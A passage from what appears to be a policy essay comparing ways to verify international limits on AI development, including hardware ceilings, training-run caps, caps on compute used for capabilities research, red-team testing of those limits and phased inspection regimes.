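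Researchers would have to test each simulated violation against both limits, even after one had caught it, to learn whether the other would have missed it. Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures because they ran every program on every test. Researchers studying AI limits would have to record whether each attempt was caught by both checks, only the chip count, only the run check, or neither.

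Researchers would need fewer attempts to detect a strong correlation than a weak one. In the example at the start of this section, where a common cause has a probability of 0.1, about 70 attempts would give them an 80% chance of detecting the correlation with a standard statistical test. If that probability were 0.02, they would need about 2,000. Even 70 realistic attempts to hide chips and disguise training would be a large programme.

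Very low failure rates are even harder to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that expert judgement is too weak to replace them. To show with 95% confidence that two limits together miss fewer than one violation in 1,000, red teams would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes, which is more evidence than anyone should expect for a treaty.

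The results would have to be reported separately for hidden and declared chips, because averaging them would conceal the dependence between the limits. Red teams should also be free to change tactics as they learn, since random attacks would overstate how well the limits work against a determined cheater. Companies and governments would need separate tests, with different budgets and different powers over the inspectors.

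One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. With so few specialists, the same people could end up designing the chip locks, approving the monitoring devices and testing both by attacking them. An authority would get better evidence from these tests if it kept some specialists out of the design work, so that the testers didn't share the designers' blind spots.

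Some common causes are hard to test this way. A red team can imitate a company that moves chips at night, but not a government that expels every inspector on the same day. To assess that risk, researchers would have to examine whether states that blocked one kind of inspection under other treaties usually blocked the others as well.

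## Would a simpler rule work as well?

A second limit has to catch enough extra cheating to justify the work it creates. In the MIRI draft, most of that work comes from the run cap, because officials have to judge what chips are doing. The hardware ceiling is largely record-keeping, and a run cap needs nearly all of the same records, so dropping the ceiling would save little work. Dropping the run cap instead would save a lot, but it would leave governments with only blunt ways to stop training.

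### The work that each limit creates

The table lists what the draft by Scher and colleagues would require for each limit.

| | Hardware ceiling | Run cap |
|---|---|---|
| Terms to define | AI chip, H100-equivalent, cluster | Training run, pre-training, post-training, how to count FLOP |
| Numbers to update | One cluster size | Three FLOP thresholds, plus a list of approved techniques |
| Routine work | A register every 90 days, approval of each chip transfer, supervised destruction of old chips | Approval of each run above 10^22 FLOP, reports of changes during it |
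| Secrets exposed | Where the chips are, how many there are, how they are connected | Code, training data, copies of the model |
| Exemptions | Small clusters; no advance notice for emergency transfers | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, anything else the Director-General considers safe |

Both limits could create a lot of routine work. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. If our company replaced its 50,000 H100s every four years, inspectors would have to oversee the destruction of about 12,500 chips a year. If it spent just 1% of its chips' time on runs slightly above 10^22 FLOP, they would also have to approve about 780 runs a year, or about two a day.

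Enforcing the two limits would also draw on the same quota of inspections. Inspectors may make at most 20 surprise visits a year to suspicious sites in any one country, whether they suspect hidden chips or a forbidden run. Each visit needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto visits to their own sites.

Updating the numbers is awkward because they have to change together. The Director-General can change both at once for thirty days, but either country could then approve one change and veto the other. A treaty could avoid this by defining the ceiling with a formula, such as the number of chips that would take two years to reach the cap, so that governments would have only one number to negotiate.

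The rules can also conflict. Suppose a university has two groups of ten H100s in different cities and connects them for a run of 10^21 FLOP. Article IV allows such a small run "without oversight or approval", but Article V treats the connected chips as a cluster of 20, which must be in a declared facility. If the university moved the chips to such a facility, Article VII would require continuous checks on their use. The draft has no rule for which article takes priority. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the complaint can go to the Executive Council. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

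Having the same inspectors check everything could reduce the extra work. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records. Companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors wouldn't need new technology. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would expose few additional secrets because rivals can already steal them by hacking or bribing staff. That seems too relaxed, because the inspectors would legally get nearly all of a company's secrets, whereas a spy takes risks to get some of them. Where possible, MIRI prefers checks that don't expose code, data or models.

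Choussat and Khoja also expect chipmakers' records to reveal how many chips exist, which would make projects hard to hide. But a count of chips doesn't show where they are, as the smuggling into China demonstrates.

### A hardware limit alone

The easiest rule to check is that the chips must be off. The MIRI draft already requires this when inspectors can't establish what a set of chips is doing, and governments could extend it to every large data centre. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code or data. A run of 10^24 FLOP on our company's 50,000 H100s would draw about 50 megawatts for 11 hours, which an ordinary electricity meter would show. But turning the chips off would also stop inference, which makes up most AI computing, so the company's customers would lose their service.

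The AI Futures Project proposed a milder version in August 2026 as an emergency first step for the United States. Companies would pause work on making their frontier models more capable, for instance by using all their compute to serve customers. Customers could keep using the models, but auditors would again have to check what the chips were doing.

Governments could instead limit how many chips each developer may use, so that a forbidden run would take two years. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit would be 16 H100s, far too few for a popular service. For 10^27 FLOP, the size at which *A Narrow Path* would ban runs, it would be about 16,000. Our company would have to give up two-thirds of its chips but could still serve many customers. A hardware limit alone is therefore a reasonable choice if only very large runs are dangerous, but using it to prevent much smaller runs would leave developers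 without enough chips to run popular services.

Neither switching chips off nor rationing them does anything about chips that inspectors haven't found.

### A run cap alone

With only a cap on training runs, the company could own any number of chips and use them all for inference. But officials would have to trust what developers declare. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that approving training runs works only if auditors can also confirm that no compute is missing from the accounts.

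Governments therefore need a list of chips to enforce a run cap, even if they don't limit the number of chips. Once they require everyone with more than a certain number of chips to register them and accept monitoring, they have a rule very similar to MIRI's ceiling. The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would be more burdensome to add, because they also ban some registered hardware.

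Lifland also objects that delaying training runs doesn't slow the research that makes them more productive. Unused improvements would pile up in what Lifland calls a "software overhang", and the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in ability. Other countries might also steal the improvements in the meantime. To address this, MIRI would restrict the research directly, while Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would limit the compute available for it.

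### A limit on the share used for capabilities research

Regulators could stop counting individual runs and instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report that share. The company would log every job, including who ran it, which chips it used, for how long and on what data. For inference, the log would also show whether the answers were later used in training. The company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

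Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after such a limit:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customers' answers reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company couldn't evade this rule by splitting a run into pieces, because every piece counts towards the same total. Small experiments, which a run cap misses, also count. Some of the reporting has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

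The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and customers, but in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They would consider dropping the exemptions for safety and product work if auditors couldn't apply them. Two governments might find it even harder to settle on a definition; a commenter on an essay by the research group Forethought doubted that the United States and China could agree on which research was acceptable.

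Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. If misclassified projects used a tenth of the compute in this category, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

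Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then, though this estimate comes from reasoning rather than a trial. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. For our company, the extra 6% would be about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 50% utilisation. Regulators who only wanted to slow research might accept that, but it is enough to hide a training run 47 times as large as the MIRI draft allows.

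### How much delay would it buy?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the blog version of the proposal, that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for a period of very fast progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they see the share cap as a way to gain time to set up stricter and more durable rules, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. They published the proposal quickly and have little confidence in any particular detail.

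A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August proposal objected that no existing US law explicitly covers compute allocation, training runs or capability caps. If so, a compulsory cap would probably need a new law, and with January 2027 only weeks away, an early start would depend on companies volunteering. The delay could also be shorter than a year if researchers can make many of their discoveries with very little compute, as Barnett's study of past innovations suggests.

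A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also wouldn't stop the amount from growing. Suppose a company cut that share from 66% to 15%. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as chip sales have been growing, its capabilities researchers would have as much compute as before within 20 months. Even at the start, 15% of our company's compute would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and a share cap would let it use all of that on one run. A ceiling on total hardware would limit the growth, and a run cap would limit how much compute could go into a single run.

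The growing stock of chips would also make it more dangerous if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A for pausing software progress while companies build huge amounts of compute, because an intelligence explosion would be much faster in that case. The LessWrong version puts the speed-up at 25 times in 2033 and about 600 times in 2040. One commenter there replied that the speed-up would be smaller, because some research has to wait for results however many chips are available. That is a good reason to doubt the figure of 600, but not to doubt that more chips would make the explosion faster. A share cap has the same weakness, since a company could quickly move chips from customers to research.

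Slowing capabilities research may also matter less than what companies do with the compute they free up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In one case, the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduced this to 51%, and the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research was less than one percentage point better. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, which leaves less to gain from slowing down, and it assumes that more compute for safety research makes AI safer. The result is most useful as a warning that giving most of the freed compute to customers, as in the "after" column above, might not be the best use of it.

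### Limits on capability

Governments could limit what models can do instead of counting compute, as Plan A would. They could set the limit in terms of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit wouldn't go out of date as training methods improved. Developers could also estimate perplexity before a training run more easily than they could estimate most abilities, because prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows.

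However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through hard problems, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal includes a cruder limit that doesn't require a test. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. Auditors would check the date training ended instead of the model's abilities, though they would also need to know which model each research job used. Neither kind of limit removes the need to find hidden chips, because nobody would submit a secret model for testing.

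### One limit first, the other later

Governments could begin with a simple limit on hardware and add more detailed rules as inspectors got better at checking them. Scher and colleagues describe one version in which monitoring would cover sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller sites later. This order suits the available tools because large sites are the easiest to find and methods for checking training need more development.

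Limits on nuclear testing also came in two steps. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those at 150 kilotons each. AI regulators probably couldn't wait eleven years to add the second limit.

Scher and colleagues also outline a slower route to their full agreement. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and some tracking of chips, then exchange data-centre locations and give notice of major training runs. They would test ways to check chip use while negotiating the bans, and only then bring both limits into force. Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

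Early, imperfect checks could give governments time to develop better ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that a first set of technical restrictions might take about a year to install, and that developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them. That would give governments about two years to prepare more secure chips. The estimate assumes that AI won't greatly speed up the search for workarounds, which is risky now that AI does a growing share of AI research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, concludes that the available methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

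The main objection is that a gradual start gives governments time to hide chips. An owner of 1,000 H100s would have more than 40 days' notice under the tiered version, and the chips would fit in about ten shipping containers. But the MIRI draft's ordinary deadline is 120 days, and negotiations would give everyone much more warning than that. A gradual start makes this problem worse mainly if governments delay collecting records as well as enforcing limits. Before signing anything, they could order sellers to preserve their records. They could also start mapping each other's data centres by then, as Scher and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies do. The strict limits could then come later without giving owners extra time to hide chips before records are collected.

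### When a second limit earns its cost

A run cap is worth adding to a hardware limit only if governments want large data centres to stay open, since switching them off would make the cap unnecessary. Inspectors also need a reliable way to tell what declared chips are being used for, and the approval threshold has to be high enough that small runs don't overwhelm them. Without these, the cap would mostly burden honest developers.

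A hardware ceiling is worth adding to a run cap or share cap if inspectors can find enough undeclared chips to make hiding them risky. It adds little work when it uses a registry that the other rule needs anyway. For a rule that lasts a year or so and covers a few American companies, an audited list of chips and a share cap might be enough. Over a longer period, a ceiling on total compute would become more important as the stock of chips grew.

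An agreement between the United States and China would probably need to limit both hardware holdings and individual training runs, because each country would expect the other to exploit whichever was left unlimited. Both governments would then have to let foreign inspectors check training runs. If they won't accept that, they would do better to agree on a coarse hardware limit, or to switch off the largest sites, than to sign a cap on training runs that neither can check.
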